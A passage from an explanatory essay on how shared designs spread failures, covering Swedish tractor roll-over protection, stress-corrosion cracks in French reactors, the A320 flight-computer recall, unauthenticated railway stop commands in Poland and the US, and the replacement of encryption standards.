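By this estimate, frames alone would have cut the death rate by almost 90% by the late 1980s. The actual rate fell sooner and further. It was about a fifth of the estimate in 1981–85 and lower still in 1986–90, although the 1986–90 figure rests on a single death.

Part of the gap probably arises because frames went first onto new tractors, which farmers drove most. By 1978, 40% of Swedish tractors were reserve machines, which Springfeldt and colleagues assume ran for 100 hours a year instead of 500. Cabs also protect better than open frames because they keep the driver inside. Newer tractors had a lower centre of gravity, and drivers had more opportunities for training. The CDC, the American public health agency, also cites better medical care but still thinks the rules contributed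 substantially to the decline.

Swedish reports of overturns that hurt someone fell from 364 to 126 while the number of tractors grew. The share that were fatal was 48% in 1959–68 and 51% in 1969–78, but this doesn't show that the frames failed, because drivers who climbed out unhurt were not counted. The rule probably caused most of the fall in reports, although nobody can say exactly how much.

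The rule required protection but did not prescribe a single design, so makers could choose anything from a bow with two pillars to a closed cab. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, a two-pillar bow does not stop the driver from being thrown out. The one person in Nebraska who died despite a frame wore no seat belt and was thrown out in this way. Sweden dealt with the problem by requiring cabs. A few frames also broke or bent badly.

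These faults did not cause simultaneous failures. One tractor overturning doesn't make another overturn, and a frame that breaks leaves its driver roughly as exposed as drivers were before 1959. The common requirement therefore added little risk here, even where several makers met it in the same inadequate way. Protection spread slowly because tractors lasted 15 to 20 years, and about a third still had none in 1972, thirteen years after the first rule.

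### What repetition saved in the French reactor programme

EDF had 56 reactors in service in 2022. ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority, divided them into five series. The reactors within each series are very similar. The CP0 and CPY series together have 32 reactors of 900 megawatts each, P4 and P'4 have 20 of 1,300 megawatts, and N4 has four of 1,450 megawatts.

Repeating a reactor design made construction cheaper. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) analyses 128 projects in France and the United States and estimates that the second reactor of a model costs 12.4% less than the first if the same firm manages both. That figure may be a little high, because in the paper's equation cost falls by 0.124% for each 1% of added experience, which compounds to about 8% when experience doubles. A firm's experience with other models brought no such saving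 and was associated with longer construction times.

Across 286 reactors in six countries, construction also went faster when a country was building fewer models at once. Simple averages don't show this, because Britain concentrated most heavily on one model at a time and took 8.6 years per reactor, while Japan built a greater variety and took 4.1. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore allowed for lasting differences between countries, as well as for reactor size and major accidents.

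Even so, French costs rose from about €920 per kilowatt for two reactors finished at Tricastin in 1980 to €2,200 for the pair finished at Chooz in 2000. American costs rose from €600 to €8,500 between 1972 and 1989. In *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, Escobar Rangel compares the first French unit with the last and finds an increase of only about 1.5 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 3.5. In the journal article of the same name, Escobar Rangel and Leveque (2015) attribute higher costs to the move to larger reactors and conclude that standardisation reduced costs significantly.

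Once the reactors are running, the main benefit of a common design is knowledge. ASNR (2026), which succeeded ASN, writes that because the reactors are similar, both EDF and the regulator have solid experience of how they run. It also warns that a generic defect in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect all of them.

### Cracks in the safety injection pipes

EDF found such a defect in October 2021 at Civaux 1, an N4 reactor. Every ten years, inspectors send ultrasound through the pipe welds to look for thermal fatigue, cracking caused by repeated heating and cooling. EDF (2022) reported that this time they found suspicious echoes near two welds on each of the four lines of the safety injection system. If the main cooling circuit breaks, this system injects water containing boron to cool the core and stop the nuclear reaction. The previous inspection, in 2011, had found no flaws.

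A reactor has four lines so that it can lose some of them. EDF calculated that it could still shut its reactors down safely after losing two, according to a presentation published by the French département of La Drôme (2022). At Civaux 1, however, all four had signs of damage in the same place. *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2022), from IRSN, then the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, explains that these pipes connect to the main cooling circuit, so a broken pipe would also leak from that circuit. The cracks could therefore have caused the accident that the system is meant to control, while also weakening the system.

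In December 2021, laboratory analysis identified stress corrosion, cracking that occurs when a susceptible metal is under tension in certain chemical conditions. Engineers had considered this stainless steel resistant to it. ASN said that no pressurised water reactor was known to have had stress corrosion on these welds.

Earlier signs of the stress corrosion had appeared in France. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022) explains that inspectors had picked up echoes at both Chooz reactors during previous ten-yearly checks and classed them as spurious. Their ultrasonic method was designed to detect thermal fatigue and was less effective at detecting stress corrosion. The N4 reactors shared this inspection method as well as a design, and the method made the defect harder to detect at more than one site.

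Once EDF knew what the echoes could mean, it shut Civaux 2 in November, ahead of schedule, and found similar signs there. It then shut the two Chooz reactors and re-examined old inspection results from the rest of the fleet. Inspectors also found cracks at Penly 1, a P'4 reactor that was already offline for its ten-yearly inspection. By the end of January 2022, five reactors were offline with known or suspected cracks. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* lists six more to be checked, at Bugey, Cattenom, Chinon and Flamanville. By July, twelve reactors were shut for investigation or repair, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves EDF's plan for checking corrosion issues* (2022).

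The early checks were slow because EDF had to cut out sections of pipe and send them to a laboratory. It carried out more than 110 of these laboratory analyses. In 2022 it developed an ultrasonic method that could measure the depth of a crack with the pipe in place.

### Why the newest reactors were most affected

EDF concluded that the most susceptible reactors were the four of the N4 series and the twelve of the P'4 series, the newest in the fleet. ASN reports that the main factors were the geometry of the pipes and the stresses that heat puts on them. In some layouts, hot water flows along the top of a pipe above cooler water, which is called thermal stratification. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, which strains the welds.

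The layout does not explain every crack. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024), a presentation by the head of ASN's pressure vessels division, reports that 972 weld inspections found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. Every stress corrosion crack of 6 millimetres or more was in a weld that workers had repaired while building the plant. To remove a flaw, they had ground out part of the weld and refilled it, which can leave the metal under greater tension.

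The deepest of these cracks was at Penly 1. In January 2022, ASN described the damage there as smaller in scale than at Civaux 1. Early in 2023, inspectors found a crack 23 millimetres deep in one of Penly's repaired welds. The walls of the affected types of pipe are 20 to 25 millimetres thick, and ASN estimated the critical depth at about 5 to 7 millimetres.

So a shared layout made whole series of reactors more vulnerable, but the deepest cracks depended on what had happened to individual welds decades earlier. Damage varied among reactors of the same design. In its 2022 checks, EDF found no stress corrosion at Cattenom 4, a P'4 reactor. Simon adds that many repaired welds had no cracks, that water temperatures vary even between plants of one design, and that experts still did not fully understand the role of oxygen in the water.

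Because layout was not the only cause, EDF had to inspect every weld that builders had repaired on these systems, in all series, and take samples from the rest. It could not test a few reactors in each series and apply the result to the others.

### Losing output without losing safety

A system loses safety when it can no longer prevent an accident and loses availability when people cannot use it. A precautionary shutdown gives up availability to protect safety. No pipe broke in the French reactors, so the main harm was lost electricity production.

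EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* puts the year's nuclear output at 279 terawatt-hours (TWh), 23% less than in 2021. RTE (2023), the company that runs the French transmission grid, reports that 54% of nuclear capacity was available on average, compared with 73% in 2015–2019. Corrosion was only one reason. RTE's *Bilan électrique 2022* (2023) divides the average loss from an installed capacity of 61.4 gigawatts (GW) as follows:

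| Cause | Average capacity lost in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Routine maintenance and work to extend reactor lifetimes | 10.5 GW |
| Maintenance delayed by the Covid-19 pandemic | 2.8 GW |
| Special shutdowns and longer outages at reactors checked for corrosion | 10.2 GW |
| Other breakdowns and delays | 3.9 GW |

Corrosion checks and repairs therefore account for up to 37% of the lost capacity. The share may be lower, because some outages at these reactors ran long for other reasons. Over a year at full power, 10.2 GW would produce 89 TWh, slightly more than the whole fall in output from 2021.

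On 28 August 2022, 65% of France's nuclear capacity was offline. EDF had concentrated inspections in the summer so that more reactors would be running in winter, when demand is highest. France avoided supply interruptions, but it became a net importer of electricity for the first time in forty years and burned more gas. An unusually warm autumn helped by reducing the need for heating, but a drought had cut hydroelectric output to its lowest since 1976. ASN had warned as early as 2013 that the country needed spare capacity in case a generic fault stopped several reactors at once.

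The division into series limited the damage. If all 56 reactors had been as susceptible as the N4 series, EDF would have had to choose between running suspect reactors and shutting down the source of about two-thirds of France's electricity. Such a choice also puts safety at risk, because the prospect of losing that much electricity gives the operator a reason to keep suspect reactors running.

### The A320 recall

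On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The rest of the flight was uneventful.

Airbus's first analysis pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These control the tail elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the wing ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The affected version was ELAC L104.

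On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The following July, EASA replaced the order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which described the worst case as an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. Even then, EASA called the computer fault only a "possible contributing factor" in the October event.

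News reports put the recall at about 6,000 aircraft, but not every aircraft covered by the directive needed the repair. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 needed it. The rest could keep flying, but the directive barred airlines from putting them into an affected configuration. The FAA estimated that the repair would take three hours per aircraft, or $255 in labour.

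Older aircraft needed different hardware to fix the problem, while newer ones could go back to earlier software, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Mechanics could change the software between flights, in a few hours at most. Since going back to the earlier version was enough to fix the newer aircraft, the weakness was probably in something changed in L104. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that other parties were responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, 2025).

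L104 may itself have been a safety improvement. In Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), the title of one modification that installed it includes "safety beyond standard". According to the alert, the problem affects only certain combinations of L104 with other equipment, such as particular wingtips, which helps explain why so many aircraft did not need the repair.

### Two types of computer in each aircraft

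An aircraft in flight cannot stop when a computer fails, so Airbus gave the A320 a second type of computer that can control the elevators. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) normally share this work. If both fail, the spoiler elevator computers (SECs) take over, using different processors and separately developed software. Each computer contains two units with different programs, one to calculate the command and one to check it. If their results differ, the computer disconnects and another takes its place.

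This is design diversity within one aircraft, though Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to count on full independence. The backup also needs time to take over, and it can't help if a violent movement has already damaged the structure. That is why EASA could not leave a suspect ELAC in service just because the aircraft also had SECs.

The same arrangement makes a recall more likely. Suppose each type of computer has a 1% chance per year of revealing a defect that forces airlines to withdraw it, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that both types prove defective in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. But an airline needs both types working before it sends an aircraft out, because otherwise the flight would start without its backup. The chance that at least one type proves defective in a given year is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%, compared with 1%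 for a single type.

| | One type of computer | Two types in each aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a defect affects every computer on board | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that the fleet has to stop for repairs | 1% | 1.99% |

Every A320 has the same two types of computer. Having a second type makes it a hundred times less likely that defects affect all the computers on one aircraft, but it nearly doubles the chance that the whole fleet must stop flying, because a defect in either type concerns every A320.

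Protecting the availability of the fleet would require aircraft that differ from one another. An airline that flies both Airbus and Boeing aircraft has some of this protection, but it must train crews and stock parts for both. In November 2025, differences in version and equipment happened to provide some of the same protection, since nearly three-quarters of the American aircraft covered by the directive didn't need the change.

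### Detection, shutdown and repair

| | Swedish tractors | French reactors | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the danger became known | Overturning accidents from the 1920s onwards | Ultrasonic echoes at one reactor, October 2021 | A brief descent on one flight, 30 October 2025 |
| Precaution | None; farmers kept driving | Five reactors offline by January 2022, twelve by July | No passenger flights in affected aircraft after 29 November 2025 until repaired |
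| Repair | Frames and cabs, compulsory in stages from 1959 to 1981 | New pipes where needed, with the 16 most susceptible reactors due for completion by the end of 2023 | Earlier software or different hardware, about three hours' work per aircraft |

Airbus could repair aircraft quickly because an earlier version of the computer was available and airlines already had experience with it. EDF had no earlier pipe to go back to, so it needed steel, welders and months of access to each reactor. Both companies started repairs before anyone fully understood the fault. In 2022 EDF decided to replace all the pipes on the relevant systems of the P'4 reactors without waiting to learn which ones had cracked. EDF said that doing the same job at many reactors let it organise the work on an industrial scale and schedule it more efficiently.

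### Whether common designs cause more defects

A repeated design is not necessarily more likely to contain a mistake than one used once. The layout of the N4 and P'4 pipes would have strained the welds just as much in a single reactor. If EDF had commissioned a different layout for each of those sixteen reactors, some layouts might have been better and others worse.

Building many aircraft to one design makes a rare fault easier to find. Suppose a fault appears once in every ten million flights. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each making four flights a day, completes almost nine million flights a year, so the fault should appear in a little over a year. In a fleet of 60, it would take more than a century. If the 6,000 aircraft were split among a hundred unrelated designs, with 60 aircraft each and each design having its own equally rare fault, passengers would face just as many failures in the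 first year. But each failure would lead to the repair of only 60 aircraft, and it could take a hundred failures to find all the faults.

The calculation favours the common design only if the first event is mild enough to serve as a warning and the faults appear one at a time. The JetBlue event was mild enough, but faults triggered by solar radiation may not appear one at a time, since a solar storm can affect many aircraft on the same day. A staged rollout might not have caught this fault, because a small trial group could fly for years without meeting the conditions that trigger it.

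The reactors' common design clearly helped once EDF had identified the first cracks. EDF learned from the result at Civaux 1 which welds to examine at Civaux 2, and it reinterpreted the old echoes from Chooz. Before that, having one operator with one inspection method had made the cracks harder to detect. A second operator using different equipment might have recognised them earlier, though no operator abroad had done so.

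A working group of European nuclear regulators, chaired by ASN, then recommended that new reactors have fewer welds in these pipes and less thermal stratification, and that builders record every weld repair. The group also recommended resistant steels, such as low-carbon stainless steel, but that steel will not be enough by itself, because the pipes that cracked were already made of it. EDF plans to build at least six reactors of its next model, the EPR2. By early 2024 it had not signed the contracts for their pipes, so it could still change the design.

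## Radio commands that stop trains

EDF and Airbus were each responsible for a design, so each could organise its repair. Railways rely on shared commands that no company can change alone. In Poland, railway staff can send a radio signal that stops every train nearby. In North America, the driver of a freight train can use a radio command to apply the brakes from the last car. Both commands exist to prevent accidents, but neither includes authentication, a check that the sender is entitled to give the command.

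### The Polish radio-stop signal

Radio-stop makes all trains within range brake automatically. Any driver or signaller can send the signal without proving who they are, because they may have only seconds to act. A driver who sees a car stuck on a crossing, or a signaller who notices two trains heading towards each other, may not know which trains are nearby or which companies run them. Ireneusz Merchel, who in 2023 was president of the national network's manager, PKP PLK, said the system had prevented many dangerous events, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

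Outsiders can send the signal too. According to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, someone stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin at about 23:30 on Friday 25 August 2023, and traffic resumed around 02:00. More false signals followed that weekend. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports a total of nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains by 13:00.

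Police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, and prosecutors charged both with endangering rail traffic. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that railway staff in some places also heard the Russian anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. A deputy interior minister saw the incidents as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The security website Niebezpiecznik thought they were most likely pranks and objected to the word "hacking", because the signal is unencrypted and its description is public.

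Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who leads an association of Polish security officers, said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that PKP PLK was already recording several hundred false stops a year, mostly as hooliganism. An open command gives a saboteur the same power as a hooligan, so a long record of minor abuse is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

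### Braking a freight train from the rear

A pipe of compressed air runs the length of a freight train. To brake, the driver lets air out at the locomotive, and the fall in pressure travels down the pipe and applies the brakes on each car. If a hose bursts, the pressure falls and the train brakes by itself. But if something blocks the pipe, the fall in pressure may not reach the cars behind the blockage, in which case their brakes stay off.

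A two-way end-of-train device sits on the last car, connects to the brake pipe and reports the pipe's pressure to the locomotive by radio. When the driver sends an emergency command, the device starts braking from the rear.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997) made the device compulsory on many American freight trains. The agency had identified 26 accidents that the device might have prevented. Two of them happened at Cajon Pass in California. In December 1994, a train ran into the back of a coal train there, seriously injuring two crew members. In February 1996, another derailed on a steep descent, killing two of its crew.

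Congress had told the agency to base its rule on performance, but the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, set a standard radio protocol that several manufacturers build to. That protocol has no authentication, so strangers can forge the brake command to any device that uses it.

### Twenty years of warnings

On 10 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed this weakness as CVE-2025-1727 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the weakness affects all versions of the protocol, and manufacturers have confirmed it in devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. An attacker could use it to stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, though CISA knew of no such attack.

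Siemens told its customers that it planned no software fix and had no countermeasure for its own products, because the flaw was in the protocol. If a single manufacturer had added authentication, its rear devices would have rejected commands from every locomotive that still followed the standard.

Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found the weakness in 2012. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives his account of what followed. He and a predecessor of CISA spent years trying to persuade the AAR to fix it, but the AAR wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which was hard to provide without endangering a train. Eric Reuter found the same flaw independently and presented it at a security conference in 2018. Smith later learned that someone had reported it to the AAR as early as 2005.

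The dispute became public in January 2016, after a magazine article based largely on Smith's claims. The AAR's Tom Farmer responded that freight railways had never had a derailment caused by a compromised network, according to *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016). Although the railways had agreed on how to command the brakes, Farmer confirmed that the industry had no formal common standard for network security and that each railway followed its own practices.

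Farmer's point about derailments is weaker than it would be for an ordinary mechanical fault. Twenty years of a brake valve working on thousands of trains is good evidence that it rarely fails by chance, but the absence of attacks over the same period may only mean that nobody has wanted to carry one out.

People disagree about how much damage an attacker could do. Smith says someone could shut down the entire national railway. Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. CISA's advisory, however, rates attack complexity as low. Butera's point about access is the stronger one, since an attacker has to be within radio range of each train. This would make a national shutdown difficult to organise but do little to protect any one train.

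### The American replacement

In April 2025, the AAR chose a new radio standard for the link, according to Ondas (2025), a company that helped develop it and hopes to sell the equipment. Ondas estimated that railways would have to upgrade more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices, and expected the work to begin in 2026. FDD's *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave a start date of 2027. It also reported Smith's estimate that full replacement could take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion, or about $100,000 per device. On that timetable, the old link would remain in use until at least 2032, 27 years after the first reported warning.

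Ondas presented the new standard mainly as a way to run longer trains, though it also promised better radio security. The AAR said next-generation devices would "securely enhance reliability" (quoted in Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*). Neither said in these statements whether the new devices would authenticate brake commands. In its advisory, CISA said only that the standards committees knew of the weakness and were investigating solutions.

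### Open and locked stop commands

Anyone can use an open stop command in an emergency, and anyone can abuse it. A locked command, which works only after authentication, resists abuse but can fail when someone needs it:

- **The key.** A locomotive visiting from another operator may carry an expired key or none at all.
- **The network.** If the check depends on a central system, a fault there can disable the command everywhere. In June 2026, Germany's trains stood still for about two hours after a digital communication system failed, as Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported. The trains waited safely at stations, but an emergency command that depended on such a system would have been unavailable too.
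- **The clock.** Many authenticated messages carry the time, so that nobody can record a genuine command and send it again later. A receiver whose clock is wrong may then reject a real emergency.

How reliable a lock must be depends on how often people need the command and how much harm a false stop does. A hypothetical network has 100 real emergencies and 500 false stops a year. A lock that prevents every false stop but wrongly rejects one real command in a thousand would, over ten years, prevent 5,000 false stops and cause an average of one missed emergency. It is worth having if a missed emergency does less than 5,000 times as much harm as a false stop.

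If each false stop delays five trains by ten minutes, with 200 passengers on each train, then 5,000 false stops take up about 95 years of passengers' time. A collision that kills ten people loses several times as many years of life. So if a missed emergency usually leads to such a collision and false stops cause only delay, the open command is better unless the lock fails less than one time in a thousand.

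This argument for openness is much stronger in Poland than in the United States. Radio-stop has to work between strangers, whereas an American rear device needs to respond only to the locomotive at the front of its own train. Staff could give both ends a key when they assemble the train and test the link before it leaves, so they would find most problems with keys in the yard.

### Whether a false stop is harmless

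Merchel said that false stops never affect safety and usually do not disrupt traffic. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, he explained that the signaller and driver contact each other at once, and if nobody nearby sent the signal, the trains leave within minutes. He said passenger trains were delayed by anywhere from less than a minute to somewhat more than ten minutes. On the first night near Szczecin, however, traffic resumed about two and a half hours after the first stops.

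A stopped train is usually safe, whereas stopping a robot safely can be harder than cutting its power. But a train can also be stopped in a dangerous place. In April 2025, the ABW, Poland's internal security agency, helped catch a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes this as creating a risk of a major transport disaster. The agency did not explain the danger, but a train on a bridge is hard for passengers to leave and for rescuers to reach.

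Hard braking can also damage trains. During a drivers' strike in September 2026, excessive braking shifted the metal tyres on the wheels of two Polish trains, according to Rynek Kolejowy's *Znowu przesunięte obręcze w pociągach PKP Intercity. Przez strajk maszynistów*. Radio-stop was not involved, and one false stop is unlikely to have the same effect, but a sudden stop can throw standing passengers to the floor.

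A stopped train blocks the trains behind it, and a long freight train may also block road crossings. MxV Rail's *Brake System End-of-Car Arrangement Tests* attributes considerable service interruptions to unintended emergency braking when air hoses separate. Those stops probably last longer than stops caused by a false radio command, because the conductor has to reconnect the hoses before the train can leave.

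Merchel's "never" is therefore too strong, although most false stops in Poland seem to have caused only delay. Repeated false alarms may do more harm indirectly, if drivers and signallers start to assume that the next one is false too. The American weakness is more serious because CISA also warns of brake failure, which can't be called harmless on the ground that a stopped train is safe.

### Why compatibility delays the repair

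PKP PLK had planned to replace its analogue radios gradually, while it installed GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways. After the August incidents, it decided to move faster. Merchel said the change would cost about 200 million zloty, mostly for the companies that run the trains, and that every operator would have to take part. At that time, 42% of the train operators' devices still had to be replaced, and PKP PLK expected to need another year.

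The old signal stayed in use longer than forecast. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the analogue system could be switched off completely only once GSM-R was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). About 1,600 kilometres of line had GSM-R, and the current project covered about 13,800 kilometres. The ministry could not give a completion date because PKP PLK was in mediation with the contractor over the schedule. Meanwhile, PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones suited to a modified signal that is harder to imitate. It could introduce that signal only after successful tests and with the train operators' agreement.

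Old and new equipment have to work together until every operator has switched to the new equipment. A new train that ignored the old signal would also ignore a real warning from a driver with an old radio, so it must keep responding to that signal, even when it is forged. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania migracji do GSM-R*, therefore called for a risk assessment of the change that covers both the network manager and the train operators.

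Operators also have less incentive to pay for new radios early, because an operator that replaces all its radios gets little protection from false stops until its slowest competitor has done the same. A common deadline would solve this problem, but it would have to give the operators with the least money enough time.

American railways could benefit sooner, because each train needs only its own locomotive and rear device to match. But railways move this equipment from train to train. If half the locomotives and half the rear devices have been upgraded and staff pair them at random, only a quarter of trains will have new equipment at both ends. If 80% of each have been upgraded, 64% of trains will. Pairing new locomotives with new rear devices would protect more trains early on. But a new rear device is no safer if it still accepts the old command, so it must refuse that command whenever its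 locomotive is also new.

Small railways may be the last to change. FDD reports that in November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration proposed rules requiring railways to have programmes to manage cyber risk, at an estimated cost of $1 million a year to the companies affected. The rules would cover only about 70 of some 600 freight railways. They would exempt most small operators, whose old equipment the larger ones may have to accommodate.

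## Encryption standards and their replacement

The American brake command has no authentication. Most other networks authenticate commands and encrypt messages, nearly all with the same few algorithms. Each algorithm is a published mathematical procedure, and only the key, a long secret number, differs between users. If someone finds a mathematical way to break an algorithm, all its users are exposed at once, whoever wrote their software.

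Public-key algorithms have two main uses. Key agreement lets two computers establish a shared secret over a connection that others can monitor. A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message, such as a command or a software update.

### Why the algorithms are public

Computers need a common algorithm to exchange encrypted messages, but its designers can keep it secret. Secrecy can hide weaknesses, as it did in TETRA, a European radio standard for police and emergency services. Although TETRA was widely used, outsiders could not examine its encryption algorithms until 2023, when the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue published an analysis after reconstructing them. One algorithm reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about four billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

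RSA, the first practical public-key algorithm, has been public since 1978. Its security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem mathematicians have studied for about 350 years, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Publishing a fast factoring method would make a researcher famous, so the lack of a published one is fairly good evidence that it is hard to find. It is weaker evidence that intelligence agencies haven't found one, because they employ many mathematicians and have reasons to keep a discovery secret.

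### Heartbleed: a faulty implementation

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. OpenSSL was then the most popular encryption library, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). The encryption algorithms were sound, and so was the specification of the affected feature, a short message that tests whether a connection is still alive. The specification required software to discard any such message with an impossible length, but OpenSSL's code left out the check.

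Netcraft, a company that surveys websites, estimated that about half a million trusted sites, roughly one in six of those using encryption, were vulnerable. Servers that used libraries other than OpenSSL were not affected. OpenSSL released a fix the day the flaw was disclosed, but site owners also had to replace keys and passwords that might have leaked, because attackers could still use stolen ones after the fix.

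Publishing code or an algorithm allows people to check it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The faulty OpenSSL code had been open to inspection for two years. Thousands of companies relied on the library, but it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and hardly anyone paid to have it checked.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a distrusted specification

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG had a problem in its specification. The US standards institute NIST published the generator in 2006 as one of four generators in the same standard. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

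The generator uses two fixed constants that came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number relating them and used it to predict the generator's later output from a short sample. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard. That September, NIST advised against using the generator, which it later withdrew.

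Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept the secret number, but users could not rule it out. Careful programming did not protect them, because every program that followed the specification exactly used the same constants. Testing against the specification could not reveal the problem either.

Others could also exploit the weakness. In 2015, Juniper Networks found unauthorised changes in its firewall software, which used the generator. Researchers found that intruders had replaced one of the generator's constants, probably with one whose secret they knew.

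Replacing Dual_EC_DRBG was relatively easy because the same standard already contained three other generators. Most of them were faster, too.

### How NIST plans for a broken algorithm

Elliptic-curve cryptography offers the same protection as RSA with much smaller keys. The NSA urged users to switch to it in 2005. Ten years later, as Bellovin recounts, it told those who had not yet switched to save their money and prepare for algorithms that could resist quantum computers. RSA and elliptic curves depend on different mathematical problems, but a large enough quantum computer could solve both, so having two algorithms gave no protection against that threat.

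In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and published them so that anyone, including rival teams, could try to break them. NIST released the first three standards in August 2024. It has also chosen other algorithms, partly so that each job has an alternative built on different mathematics.

| Algorithm | Job | Mathematical basis | NIST's decision |
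|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Key agreement | Structured lattices | Standard, August 2024 |
| HQC | Key agreement | Error-correcting codes | Chosen as a reserve, March 2025 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Standard, August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard, August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | Chosen in July 2022 |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker's task is roughly to find the grid point nearest to a given position. A structured lattice follows a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller but gives attackers something extra to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use closely related lattices, so one discovery could damage both key agreement and signatures, and HQC and SLH-DSA are backups in case that happens.

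The reserve algorithms use more resources. At the lowest security level, two computers exchange about 1.6 kilobytes to agree a key with ML-KEM and about 6.7 kilobytes with HQC. When NIST chose HQC, it still told organisations to adopt ML-KEM and said it expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. Having HQC in reserve shortens the search for a replacement for ML-KEM, but it won't reduce the work of installing one until software makers include HQC in their products.

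NIST had kept a backup standard before. After researchers found weaknesses in older hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint, NIST held a competition for a new one. The winner, SHA-3, works quite differently from SHA-2, the main standard. SHA-2 has remained secure and most systems still use it, so SHA-3 has mainly served as a backup.

### Failures found before deployment

In July 2022, NIST kept four key-agreement methods for further study, including HQC and SIKE. SIKE had the smallest keys of the four and was based on a design published in 2011. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. Their attack used a theorem from 1997. Cryptographers had missed the weakness for eleven years because few of them knew that part of geometry.

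A few months earlier, Ward Beullens of IBM had broken Rainbow, a signature finalist, by recovering a key in a weekend on a laptop. These failures are a good argument for the competition, which gave people a reason to attack the algorithms before millions of products depended on them. They also show that experts can study an algorithm for years before anyone finds an easy way to break it.

The next such failure was HAWK, a candidate for a later round of signature standards. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that HAWK's designers had withdrawn it the day after Anthropic published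 the attack.

Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. No product had to change, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

### What an attacker must break in a hybrid

A hybrid uses two algorithms for one job, so that the result is safe as long as either of them holds. A common version combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM:

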